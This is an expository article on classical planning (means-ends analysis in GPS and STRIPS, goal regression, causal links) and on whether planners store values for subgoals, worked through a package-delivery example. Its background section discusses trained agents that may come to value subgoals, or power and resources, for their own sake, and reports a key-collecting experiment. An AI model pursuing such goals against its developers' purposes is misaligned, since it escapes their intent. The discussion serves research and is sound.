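# Planning without stored subgoal values: means-ends analysis, goal regression and hierarchical task networks

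## Background: knowing how to reach a subgoal and valuing it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. Most planning programs break the goal into parts and work on the parts. Some also store how they broke it up, which saves work on the next problem, but they don't store how much any part is worth. For example, such a program pursues the subgoal of getting a parcel to the airport only while the parcel has to fly, and it keeps no value for that subgoal after the run.

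Three families of planners work without stored subgoal values. Means-ends analysis chooses actions that remove differences between the current state and the goal. Goal regression starts from the goal and computes what must be true before each action. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning uses stored rules to break a task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain.

An agent that learns from reward often learns numerical values for the situations it passes through, and some AI safety researchers expect that it may then pursue intermediate steps for their own sake. A planner that reaches its goals through subgoals and discards the subgoals afterwards is a working example of using intermediate steps without valuing them for their own sake. How far this example applies to capable trained systems depends a good deal on what exactly the planner stores.

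### A package for another city

Suppose a package is in a post office in city A and must reach an address in city B. Trucks run only within a city, and planes fly only between airports. Planning researchers have used this logistics problem as a benchmark since the 1990s. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) uses a version with one plane and three cities, each with two post offices, an airport and a truck. Even in this small version, moving five packages takes about 50 to 80 actions.

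A state is a collection of facts, such as "the package is at post office A" and "truck 1 is at airport A". An operator describes an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a 2026 paper, writes the operators of the logistics problem out in full. Driving a truck requires that the truck is at the starting place and that both places lie in the same city; afterwards the truck is at the destination and no longer at the start. Flying requires that both places are airports. Loading a truck requires that truck and package are in the same place, and afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer at that place. Applying any operator is then simple bookkeeping:

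new state = (old state − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

The top-level goal is the goal or task that someone gives the agent for this run, here "the package is at the address in B". *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a plan as a sequence of operators in which each operator's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains the goal. If the trucks and the plane are already in the right places, nine actions are enough to deliver the package: load, drive and unload in city A; load, fly and unload between the airports; and load, drive and unload in city B.

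"The package is at airport A" is a subgoal, a condition the agent pursues only because it helps achieve something else. It helps because only planes travel between cities, and planes take off only from airports. If someone built a road between the cities and let trucks use it, the subgoal could disappear from the plan even though the top-level goal stayed the same.

An agent with limited time cannot work all this out afresh for every package, because the number of possible actions grows too fast. *Introduction to AI Planning* describes a haulage problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the load action alone has 45 million versions. Agents therefore have reason to store something from one problem to the next.

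### Instrumental and terminal value

Philosophers call a value terminal when an agent holds it without regard to further consequences, and instrumental when the agent holds it only for what it leads to. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper needs a car to reach the supermarket and keys to use the car, and so pockets the keys. The shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza instead. Each step mattered only for what it led to, so the news removes the reason for all of them at once, and the shopper doesn't have to be persuaded to give up each one separately.

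Yudkowsky then puts the distinction in the form of a small program. It has a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome after each action. The expected utility of an action is a weighted sum:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (utility of the outcome × its probability given the action)

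In Yudkowsky's example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Utilities are assigned to outcomes, and expected utilities to actions. Although both are numbers, Yudkowsky treats them as incompatible types in a programming language, so that using an expected utility where the program needs a utility causes an error. Giving penicillin has a high expected utility even though penicillin is not part of the program's goal.

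Instrumental value does not appear in this program, since actions lead straight to outcomes. It comes back when someone tries to make the computation tractable. If some condition B reliably leads to C however B came about, a planner that wants C can look for a way to reach B and leave the rest for later. "Package at airport A" is such a condition, because the flight goes equally well whichever truck brought the package. On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut. Yudkowsky calls it a "leaky abstraction", the programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. For example, ripping off a car door with a steam shovel achieves the subgoal of getting into the car, but a driver would not do it. In such cases the agent has to discard the cached value and work out the actual consequences.

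The ideal program never makes this kind of mistake because it caches nothing. Yudkowsky grants that it is impractical for making decisions, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. He shows that instrumental value *should* depend entirely on beliefs about what leads to what, but leaves open whether it will in an agent with limited computation.

### How an airport acquires a value

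In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and many such agents economise by storing a value function. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. For an agent that acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (Where actions have uncertain results, the bracket becomes an average over them.) Because the equation ties the value of each state to that of the next, an agent can learn the values by nudging one towards the other after every step:

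V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 when the package reaches the address in B and nothing at any other point. Count each leg of the journey as one step, set γ to 0.9 and the learning rate α to 0.5, and start every value at zero. As the agent repeats the same route, the stored numbers develop like this:

| Deliveries so far | Package at post office A | Package at airport A | Package at airport B |
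|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Airport A has never brought the agent any reward. Its number rises only because airport B's number rose first, and it settles at 0.9.

Confusing reward with value would not produce the type error Yudkowsky describes, because both are functions from states to numbers and a program will accept either in place of the other. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this confusion can do. Its example has three states: a common state with reward 0 that the agent can rarely leave, an instrumental goal with reward −1 that it must pass through, and a terminal goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. A faulty reward function assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal. If M is 100 and the chance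 of leaving the common state is one in a hundred per step, a full round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns about 1 per step under the faulty function, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. In the paper, the fault lies in the reward function, which designers may have learned from human choices that mix means with ends. An agent with a correct reward function but an outdated value function has a different problem, though its behaviour can look much the same.

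### Methods, cost-to-go and stored worth

After many deliveries, an agent could have stored a method, which is a rule for when and how to break a task into smaller ones. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) gives a method for transferring a package between cities, in which the package goes by truck to the airport, by plane to the other airport, and by truck to its destination. The rule contains no numbers. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's 2025 planner has a separate method for deliveries within one city, which needs only a truck. If the next package is going to an address in the same city, the cross-city method does not apply and the airport never becomes a subgoal.

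The agent could also have kept a cost-to-go, the estimated cost of getting from a state to one particular goal. For the goal "package at the address in B", the cost-to-go is three legs from post office A, two from airport A and one from airport B. This is nearly the same information as in the value table. Raising 0.9 to the power of the number of legs minus one gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values the table was converging to. But a cost-to-go is specific to one goal, so a planner with another goal needs another set of estimates.

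If the number attached to a subgoal no longer names a goal and guides every choice, it becomes stored worth, a value kept between runs without being recomputed from the present goal. Suppose the agent with the value table has to deliver the package across town. Airport A has a value of 0.89, and the new address, which the agent has never visited, has a value of zero. If the agent heads for the highest number, it drives to the airport. Experience corrects this only slowly. If the agent carries the package all the way to the old address and gets nothing, the value of airport B drops to 0.50, but that of airport A rises slightly, from 0.890 to 0.895, because the agent updated it before finding no reward. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the same trade-off in psychology. Looking up cached values takes little computation, but the values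 do not change until the agent has experienced the consequences for itself, whereas planning from a model of the world takes more computation and can adjust at once.

Of these kinds of stored information, only a value that isn't tied to a goal makes the agent keep heading for the airport after it no longer has a reason to go. Stored methods and costs-to-go can also be wrong or out of date, but their errors concern how to get somewhere.

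### The devaluation test

A devaluation test can detect this difference. The experimenter removes the reason for a subgoal and checks whether the agent still pursues it. The check must come before the agent can learn from fruitless attempts, because even cached values eventually change with experience. Psychologists developed the test to study habits in animals. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) applied it to mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The mice first drank their fill of that flavour, and the researchers then counted their presses while the lever delivered no drink. They compared this count with one from a day when the mice had drunk their fill of a different flavour. The equivalent test for the delivery agent is to cancel the order from city B and see whether the truck still leaves for the airport.

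An agent that fails a devaluation test does not necessarily value the subgoal it keeps pursuing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people who seemed to act from habit in earlier experiments still wanted the food, because eating their fill had not put them off it. Likewise, a test of a delivery agent is informative only if the agent has registered the cancellation and has no other package to fly. Even then, the agent might go to the airport because the sight of a package triggers a fixed routine, rather than because it has stored a value for being there. Closing the usual road would help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that values the airport would look for another route, while a fixed routine would break down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal,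 Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a devaluation test on a language model in a grid world. The model still picked up a key in 17% of runs with no door to open, though the key may simply have been a distraction.

The worry about trained agents is that they may come to value a subgoal for its own sake, because training strengthens whatever preceded reward. If every rewarded delivery passed through the airport, an agent that cares about airports behaves and scores the same as one that cares about deliveries, so the reward does not favour caring about deliveries. The two agents behave differently only when circumstances change, and by then the trained agent may be very good at reaching airports. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.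 When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although only half were useful. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists a broader case of this among the possible results of training advanced AI. Knowledge, power and resources help with almost any task, so a system might keep them as goals even where they no longer serve its developers' intended purpose. Researchers disagree about whether capable trained agents do end up like this, and the chest experiment cannot settle the question, because behaviour alone does not reveal what values the agents had stored.

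## Means-ends analysis in GPS and STRIPS

Researchers can read a hand-written planner's code to see what it stores, whereas they can only infer what a trained agent values. The General Problem Solver (GPS) is the classic program for means-ends analysis. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed it in 1957, both to solve problems and to study how people solve them. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version down to its individual subroutines.

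GPS works with objects, which describe situations, and operators, which turn one object into another. It has three types of goal:

- transform object A into object B
- reduce a difference between A and B
- apply an operator to A

Each type has a method that creates further goals. For a transform goal, GPS matches A against B. If it finds no difference, it has achieved the goal. Otherwise it creates the goal of reducing the difference, and if this produces a changed object A′, it creates the goal of transforming A′ into B. For a reduce goal, GPS looks up the difference in a table of connections, which lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference. It picks an operator it has not yet tried and creates the goal of applying it. For an apply goal, GPS compares A with the operator's conditions. If A meets them, GPS produces the new object. If not, it creates the goal of reducing the difference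 and then tries the operator again.

Newell traces a run in which GPS transforms the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS finds that R is on the wrong side and swaps the two halves. It then finds an "implies" where the goal has an "or", and rewrites that part. Finally, it swaps P and Q. The run uses ten goals and three operators.

### The package as a series of differences

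For the package delivery, GPS would need two kinds of difference: the package is in the wrong city, or it is in the right city but at the wrong place. The table would connect the first to the plane and the second to the truck. To keep the trace short, treat each leg of the journey, including loading and unloading, as one operator, and suppose that the vehicles stand ready. GPS would then create these goals:

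1. Transform the present situation into one with the package at the address in B. The match shows that the package is in the wrong city.
2. Reduce the difference in city. The table lists the plane.
3. Apply the plane. It takes packages only from airports, and this one is at the post office.
4. Reduce the difference in place between post office A and airport A. The table lists the truck.
5. Apply the truck. Its conditions hold, and the result is a situation with the package at airport A.
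6. Apply the plane to this new situation. The package reaches airport B.
7. Transform the situation at airport B into the top-level goal. The city is now right, but the place is wrong.
8. Reduce the difference in place. The table lists the truck again.
9. Apply the truck. The package reaches the address.
10. Transform this last situation into the top-level goal. No difference remains, and GPS stops.

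Airport A becomes a subgoal in step 4, and only because the package does not meet the plane's conditions.

### Is the difference ordering a stored priority?

A match can find several differences. GPS therefore has a difference ordering for each domain, which ranks the kinds of difference by difficulty, and it works on the harder ones first. In the delivery domain, a difference in city would rank above a difference in place.

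GPS also uses the ordering to choose which subgoals to try. A subgoal should be easier than the problem it came from, because it is meant to solve only part of that problem. GPS compares each new reduce goal with a related earlier one and tries the new goal immediately only if it is easier or there is nothing to compare it with. Step 4 passes this test because place ranks below city. If someone had entered the ranking in reverse, GPS would reject step 4 and set the plane aside. It can return to rejected goals later, when it looks through everything it has left untried or unfinished.

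Programmers supply this ranking in advance, it stays the same from one problem to the next, and it affects which subgoals GPS pursues. That sounds a good deal like stored worth. But the ranking is about how hard differences are to remove, and says nothing about how good it is to be anywhere. "City before place" has no effect until GPS compares the present situation with the present goal and finds a difference in city. Newell notes that the symbols for differences carry no information of their own. GPS gives a value to a reduce goal when it creates the goal, and it works the value out from the ranking and from where in the object the difference lies. (Newell describes three formulas for this and found none of them appreciably better than the others.)

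GPS would therefore do well in a devaluation test. If the customer cancels the order for city B and the next package is for an address across town, GPS finds no difference in city, so the high rank of that difference has no effect. The ranking can still be wrong for a particular problem, because it is a judgement about the whole domain. GPS then works on differences in an unhelpful order or rejects a subgoal that it needed, but it does not fly packages that should stay in town.

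### STRIPS reads differences from a failed proof

GPS needs a hand-written table of connections for every domain, but STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, works without one. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) present STRIPS as a planner for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes boxes. The robot's world needs a much larger description than a puzzle does, and STRIPS stores it as a set of logical formulas.

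STRIPS operators have the same form as those in the delivery problem, with the facts an action makes true on an add list and the facts it makes false on a delete list. STRIPS treats any fact on neither list as unchanged, which avoids a great deal of work. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) compare the program with an earlier planner by Cordell Green that planned entirely by proving theorems. Green's planner needed separate axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the position of a box when the robot moves, and it might have to prove these facts again after every step.

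STRIPS uses a theorem prover more narrowly, to try to prove the goal from the facts in the current world model. If the proof fails, the unfinished proof serves as the difference. STRIPS then looks for operators whose add lists contain the same kinds of fact as the unproved part, and checks whether those additions would allow the proof to continue. If they would, the operator is relevant and its precondition becomes a new subgoal. The add lists replace GPS's table, so nobody has to specify separately which operators reduce which differences.

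On the delivery problem, STRIPS would start from the other end of the journey. It cannot prove that the package is at the address in B. A truck in B could add this fact if the package were already somewhere in B. The plane could add *that* fact if the package were at airport A, and a truck could bring it there from anywhere in city A. STRIPS puts each new subgoal at the front of a goal list, which at its longest would read:

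(package somewhere in A, package at airport A, package somewhere in B, package at the address in B)

The first entry is already true, so STRIPS applies the truck operator to its world model, removes the entry and tests the next one. Nilsson and Fikes point out in their technical note that every subgoal on such a list stands for an attempt to apply an operator relevant to the entry after it, so the list also shows why each subgoal is there. But STRIPS still works forwards, checking one world model after another, whereas goal regression works backwards throughout.

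STRIPS tests only the first goal on its list. If an operator happened to make the top-level goal true early, STRIPS would still work through the remaining subgoals on that branch of its search before testing the top-level goal, even though those subgoals were no longer needed.

Fikes and Nilsson tried STRIPS on three tasks in a model with four rooms, a corridor, three boxes and a light switch. It found plans of six, four and five actions. The search was very direct, generating 21, 9 and 12 nodes, of which 13, 9 and 11 were on the solution path. STRIPS spent most of its time on proofs, for example 83 of the 113 seconds on the light-switch task.

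The light switch plan has an odd detour. The switch is high on the wall, so the robot has to stand on a box to reach it. In the plan, the robot goes to a box, climbs on it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson attribute the detour to the search's tendency to follow one branch as far as it goes. The operator's precondition lists being on a box before the box being next to the switch, which is probably why STRIPS achieved the two in that order and then had to undo the first. The detour wastes two actions, but working on conditions one at a time can cause worse problems, as in the block-stacking problem known as Sussman's anomaly.

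### What stays in memory

| Program | Keeps between problems | Discards after the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | its general methods; for each domain, the operators, the table of connections, the difference ordering and the routines for comparing objects | goals and their values, the objects it derived, records of the methods and operators it tried |
| STRIPS | the operator descriptions, the theorem prover and the rule for choosing which branch to continue | the world models it generated, goal lists and unfinished proofs |

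GPS keeps a record of each subgoal after achieving it. Every goal takes up 100 to 150 words of computer memory, and when space runs short, GPS moves goals to auxiliary storage. It can then recognise a goal it has already worked on and, in some cases, reuse the result. After the run, the program prints its lists of goals and objects and erases them.

STRIPS uses a numerical score to choose a branch, which raises the same question as GPS's difference ordering about whether the program stores subgoal values. The score depends on how many goals remain on the list, the number and types of predicates they contain, and the complexity of the unfinished proof. The formula is fixed, but STRIPS can't compute a score until the current problem has produced a goal list. The 1971 program also did not reuse its finished plans, though Fikes and Nilsson intended later versions to turn solutions into new operators.

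The Logic Theorist, the predecessor of GPS, did carry results over from one problem to the next. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it keep each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38. They then deleted the proved theorems and asked the program to prove one of the later ones again. It had taken about ten seconds the first time, but now it failed. When they restored a single earlier theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Each stored theorem had once been a goal, but the program used it afterwards only to prove other theorems.

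### When the difference has to grow

Means-ends analysis has difficulty when the route to the goal passes through situations that look further from it. In a mild case, the operators' preconditions are enough to get past the obstacle. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes a nine-year-old girl solving a puzzle about three men who want to cross a river. They weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200. The girl sends the two lighter men across and then gets stuck, because "someone has to sail the boat back". Sending a man back increases the number of men on the wrong bank, so a solver that only took steps towards the goal would stop here. In VanLehn's simulation of her reasoning by means-ends analysis, the boat's return becomes a subgoal because the heaviest man needs the boat, even though the goal doesn't specify where the boat should be.

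The puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals is harder. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After the fifth, two missionaries and two cannibals have arrived, and one of each is still waiting. The boat has to go back, and there are five possible crews:

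- One missionary, one cannibal or two cannibals would each leave missionaries outnumbered on one of the banks.
- Two missionaries would undo the crossing they have just made.
- One missionary and one cannibal would be safe, but then four people would be on the wrong bank again.

The last crew is the right one. The need for the boat gives GPS a reason to send it back, but no reason to send two people in it, and a single rower looks better when measured by how many people still have to cross. GPS can still find the move by trying the operators one after another. It also checks new objects against those it has already derived, so it would detect that sending two missionaries back leads to an earlier situation. But at the hardest step of the puzzle it relies on trial and error, which requires a lot of computation in larger problems.

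An accurate cost-to-go, here the number of crossings left, would settle the choice. Six crossings remain before this move and five after it, but seven would remain if the two missionaries went back. Planners therefore have a good practical reason to use such numbers, even if they don't need stored subgoal values.

### How general GPS was

Newell's 1963 version of GPS came with only two domains, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The general part of the program took about 4,700 words of memory, the logic part another 2,100 and the missionaries part 900. The river crossings did not fit the form of the logic operators, so the programmers wrote a special routine for them. To add a domain, a user had to supply its operators, table of connections and difference ordering, and a way of comparing its objects.

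George Ernst and Newell's 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, reports tests of a later version on eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, parsing sentences, measuring water with jugs and the Tower of Hanoi. The same basic methods could handle all of them. However, the tasks were easy by human standards, and Ernst and Newell still had to specify the objects, operators and differences for each one. Generality also depended on how the program represented a problem. The representation had to be broad enough to express a new task, yet simple enough for GPS to find differences and match operators to them, so extending the representation often meant reworking how GPS performed these steps.

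The Tower of Hanoi shows how much the person who specifies the differences can contribute, since anyone who can rank them correctly by difficulty already understands most of the puzzle. The solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If the differences are ranked by disk size, with the largest disk as the most difficult, means-ends analysis moves the smaller disks out of the way in the right order and leads straight to the solution.

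## Goal regression: deriving subgoals backwards from the goal

Goal regression computes subgoals from the operator descriptions alone, so it doesn't need the ranking of differences that a person had to supply to GPS for each new domain. To achieve a goal, the planner finds an action that would achieve it under certain conditions, then looks for a way to bring about those conditions. It repeats this until it reaches conditions that already hold. *Goal Regression*, a paper on the method's logical foundations, traces the basic idea back at least to Aristotle.

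At each step the planner has a goal set g, which contains the facts that must be true at that point in the plan. It begins with the top-level goal. To step back through an action a, it first checks that a makes at least one fact in g true and makes none of them false. If pre(a) stands for the preconditions of a and add(a) for the facts it makes true, then:

earlier goal set = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

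Bonet and Geffner (2001) define the search of their backward planner HSPr this way in *Planning as heuristic search*. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) start from the same formula to ask when a neural network can carry out such a search.

### Why the formula gives the weakest condition

Suppose the agent carries out a in some state. A fact in g is true afterwards if a made it true, or if it was already true and a did not make it false. Since a makes nothing in g false, all of g is true afterwards exactly when the facts in g that a does not add were true before. The agent can carry out a only if the preconditions of a were true as well. The earlier goal set consists of exactly these facts and preconditions. If any of them is false beforehand, either the agent cannot carry out a or part of g is still false afterwards.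 The earlier goal set is therefore the weakest condition under which a leads to g, meaning that it includes everything this step needs and nothing more.

The two checks rule out useless steps. If a makes some fact in g false, g cannot hold right after a, whatever state a is applied in. If a adds nothing in g, the formula returns all of g plus the preconditions of a, which is at least as hard to achieve as g.

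Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* proves the same equivalence for a richer language, in which an action's effects can depend on the circumstances. It also covers actions with several possible outcomes. The planner regresses the goal through each outcome separately and requires all the resulting conditions to hold together. For example, if bad weather can divert the plane to another city, no condition before take-off guarantees that it lands at airport B, so a planner that must guarantee the goal cannot use the flight.

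### Regressing the delivery

The planner starts with the package delivered to city B and works backwards. The table leaves out facts that never change, such as which city each place is in.

| Action, last one first | Goal set before the action |
|---|---|
| none yet | package at the address in B |
| unload the package from truck B at the address | package in truck B; truck B at the address |
| drive truck B from airport B to the address | package in truck B; truck B at airport B |
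| load the package into truck B at airport B | package at airport B; truck B at airport B |

In the third row, driving adds "truck B at the address", so the truck's starting place replaces this fact. "Package in truck B" stays, because driving does not affect it. In the last row, "package at airport B" appears for the first time, as a precondition of loading.

Six more steps take the planner back through the flight and the drive in city A. The final goal set has four conditions: the package and truck A are at the post office, the plane is at airport A, and truck B is at airport B. If all four are true at the start, the nine-action plan is complete. These are the exact conditions under which this plan works, so some programs use regression to learn when a method applies.

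A goal set omits facts the plan does not need. Bonet and Geffner point out that it stands for every state in which its members are true, whereas a set of facts in forward search describes a single state. In the small logistics problem with three cities and five packages, the last goal set in the table fixes the locations of one package and one truck. The plane and the other two trucks can each be in three places, and the other four packages can each be in any of nine places or four vehicles, so the goal set covers 27 × 13⁴, or 771,147, states.

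Now suppose the package is going to an address in city A instead. The goal sets are:

1. package at the address in A
2. package in truck A; truck A at the address
3. package in truck A; truck A at post office A
4. package at post office A; truck A at post office A

Both facts in the last set are already true, so the planner stops with a plan of three actions. No airport appears in the chain. An exhaustive search might still consider an airport on a side branch, since the truck could also drive to the address from airport A. But that branch requires the package to be at the airport, which would take a separate trip, so a planner searching for the shortest plan finds the direct route first.

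The agent with the value table would have driven to the airport, because its table still held the airport's value from earlier deliveries. Goal regression is the clearest case of a planner working out a subgoal's importance afresh, because a fact becomes a subgoal only if a chain of actions leads from it to the present goal.

### Sussman's anomaly

The delivery has a single top-level goal. When there are several, a planner may try to achieve them one at a time. A three-block problem named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman shows how this can fail. A red and a green block stand on a table, and a blue block is on top of the red one. The two goals are to have the red block on the green one and the green block on the blue one. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

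Suppose the planner works on the goal "red on green" first. It moves blue to the table and puts red on green. Green now has to go on blue, but red is on top of it, so the planner must take red off, put green on blue, and then put red back. The plan takes five moves.

The other order is worse. The planner puts green on blue while blue is still on red, so it then has to take both off to free the red block. If it keeps achieving whichever goal is false, it needs seven moves in all. The shortest plan has three: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green. The first and third moves serve "red on green", and the second serves "green on blue", so a planner that finishes one goal before starting the other cannot find this plan.

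Subgoals are serializable if an agent can achieve them one after another without undoing earlier ones. From this starting position, the two goals are not serializable in either order.

### Waldinger's repair

In 1977 Richard Waldinger proposed a way to work on one goal at a time and still find the short plan. His strategy, described in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger, 1981), is to make a plan for one goal and then modify it to achieve the other goal as well, using regression to find where in the plan to make the change.

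The two-move plan for "red on green" moves blue to the table and then red onto green. The planner cannot achieve "green on blue" at the end without undoing the first goal, so it regresses "green on blue" through the last move. Moving red does not affect whether green is on blue, so it is enough for green to be on blue just before red moves. At that point blue is on the table and nothing covers either block, so the planner inserts "green onto blue" there. The inserted move does not interfere with the last one, so the result is the three-move plan.

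Starting from the other goal also works. The first plan is then to put green on blue, and adding "red on green" requires that nothing is on the red block. Regressing this requirement through the existing move leaves it unchanged, so the planner can satisfy it before that move by putting blue on the table.

Waldinger applied the strategy to computer programs as well as plans. One example is a program that swaps the values of two variables, x and y, which start as 1 and 2. Copying y into x gives x its new value but overwrites the 1 that must end up in y. If the last step copies a third variable, t, into y, then t must hold 1 at that point. Regressing this condition through "copy y into x" shows that t must already hold 1 before that step. This becomes a new subgoal, and the program achieves it by first copying x into t, while x still holds 1.

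Computing conditions backwards was already familiar in programming. As Rintanen notes, Tony Hoare's rules for reasoning about programs and Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions both use it to work out what must be true before an assignment.

### Causal links: a reason for each subgoal

Waldinger's method has to find the right place in a sequence of steps, whereas partial-order planners avoid fixing the sequence too early. They collect the steps a plan needs and order two of them only when there is a reason to. A special start step supplies the facts true at the outset, and a special end step has the top-level goal as its preconditions.

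To keep track of why each step is there, Austin Tate introduced causal links in a 1977 planner called NONLIN. A causal link consists of a step that supplies a fact, the fact itself, and a step that needs it. The delivery plan contains this one:

unload from the plane → package at airport B → load into truck B

A link amounts to an explicit reason for a subgoal. For example, the package has to be at airport B so that the agent can load it into the truck. Loading is linked to unloading at the address, which is linked to the end step. Following these links to the top-level goal shows why the package should be at the airport.

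A plan can need the same subgoal for several reasons. Truck B has to be at airport B both to load the package and to begin the drive that follows, so the plan has two links for this fact. If someone redirects the package to an address in city A, the end step no longer requires anything in city B, and all the links that led only to the old address are no longer needed.

Links also protect subgoals. If another step would make the fact false and could fall between the two linked steps, the planner has to put that step before the first or after the second. In the blocks problem, this settles the order. Moving green onto blue requires that nothing is on green, which is true from the start. Moving red onto green would make that false, and since no step can come before the start, red has to move after green. Putting green on blue would likewise prevent the agent from moving blue to the table, so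 blue has to move first. The planner arrives at the shortest plan without building part of the tower and taking it down.

In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt give a simple planner of this kind, based on Tate's NONLIN. It is sound (its plans work) and complete (it can find a plan whenever one exists). They note that Tate's procedure does not have to check whether a condition holds in every possible ordering of an unfinished plan, a test that other planners of the time relied on.

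The planner rejects orderings that would spoil a subgoal, which may look like valuing it, but this protection lasts only from the step that supplies the fact to the step that needs it. Once the agent has loaded the package into truck B, the plan no longer requires the package to be at the airport.

### Growing and impossible goal sets

Regression can produce many subgoals. Each step back removes the facts that an action adds and brings in all its preconditions, so an action with several preconditions can enlarge the goal set. In the delivery example, the goal set grows from one fact to four, and delivering five packages would require more. Mao and colleagues observe that the running time of plain backward search depends on the length of the plan and the size of these sets, and in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts.

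Many of the sets are also impossible to achieve. In the blocks problem, suppose the planner tries "green onto blue" as the last move. Regressing the full goal through it gives a set that contains both "red on green" and "nothing on green", which no state can satisfy. The move still passes both checks, because it adds one fact in the goal and deletes none. A planner that does not detect the contradiction may spend a long time trying to achieve the set.

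Bonet and Geffner's HSPr therefore computes pairs of facts that can never be true together. A pair qualifies if the two facts are not both true at the start and every action that adds one of them either deletes the other or requires something that rules the other out. HSPr starts from a list of candidate pairs, removes those that fail the test, and repeats until no more fail. It then discards any goal set that contains one of the remaining pairs. The procedure does not find every impossible pair, and it cannot detect when three facts can be true two at a time but not all together.

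HSPr also estimates how many actions it takes to achieve each fact from the starting state. For "package at airport A" the estimate is three actions (load, drive and unload). HSPr adds up the estimates for the facts in a goal set to decide which set to try next. Changing the destination does not change these estimates, but like GPS's difference ordering they measure only difficulty, and HSPr uses them only for facts that regression has already put into a goal set. HSPr computes them afresh for each problem.

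HSPr computes these costs only once per problem, so it generated search states six to seven times as fast as a similar forward planner, which had to recompute its estimates in every state. But Bonet and Geffner found that searching backwards did not help in many problems and hurt in several. *Revisiting Regression in Planning*, by Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues, reports that researchers later mostly abandoned backward search because of its disadvantages.

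### Deciding whether a plan exists

Some of the difficulty lies in planning itself. Bylander (1994) proves in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

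Memory is the right measure because plans can be extremely long. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. To find out whether a plan of at most this length exists, an algorithm can guess the state in the middle and check each half the same way, then each quarter, and so on. It finishes one half before starting the other and reuses the memory, so it never holds more than about 20 intermediate states. It can be very slow, however, because it may have to try every possible state as the midpoint.

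For the other half of the proof, Bylander shows how to turn any computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Facts describe the contents of the memory, and each operator carries out one step. Deciding whether a plan exists is then as hard as deciding whether the computation ends in a particular result.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every operator has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander found that an algorithm can decide it in polynomial time if each operator has one precondition and the number of top-level goals has a fixed limit. Each regression step then removes at least one fact from the goal set and adds at most one, so the set never grows. With more preconditions, even a single goal can expand into many subgoals. The problem is also easy when operators have no preconditions, and Bylander remarks that this is the only easy case that means-ends analysis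 appears to solve easily.

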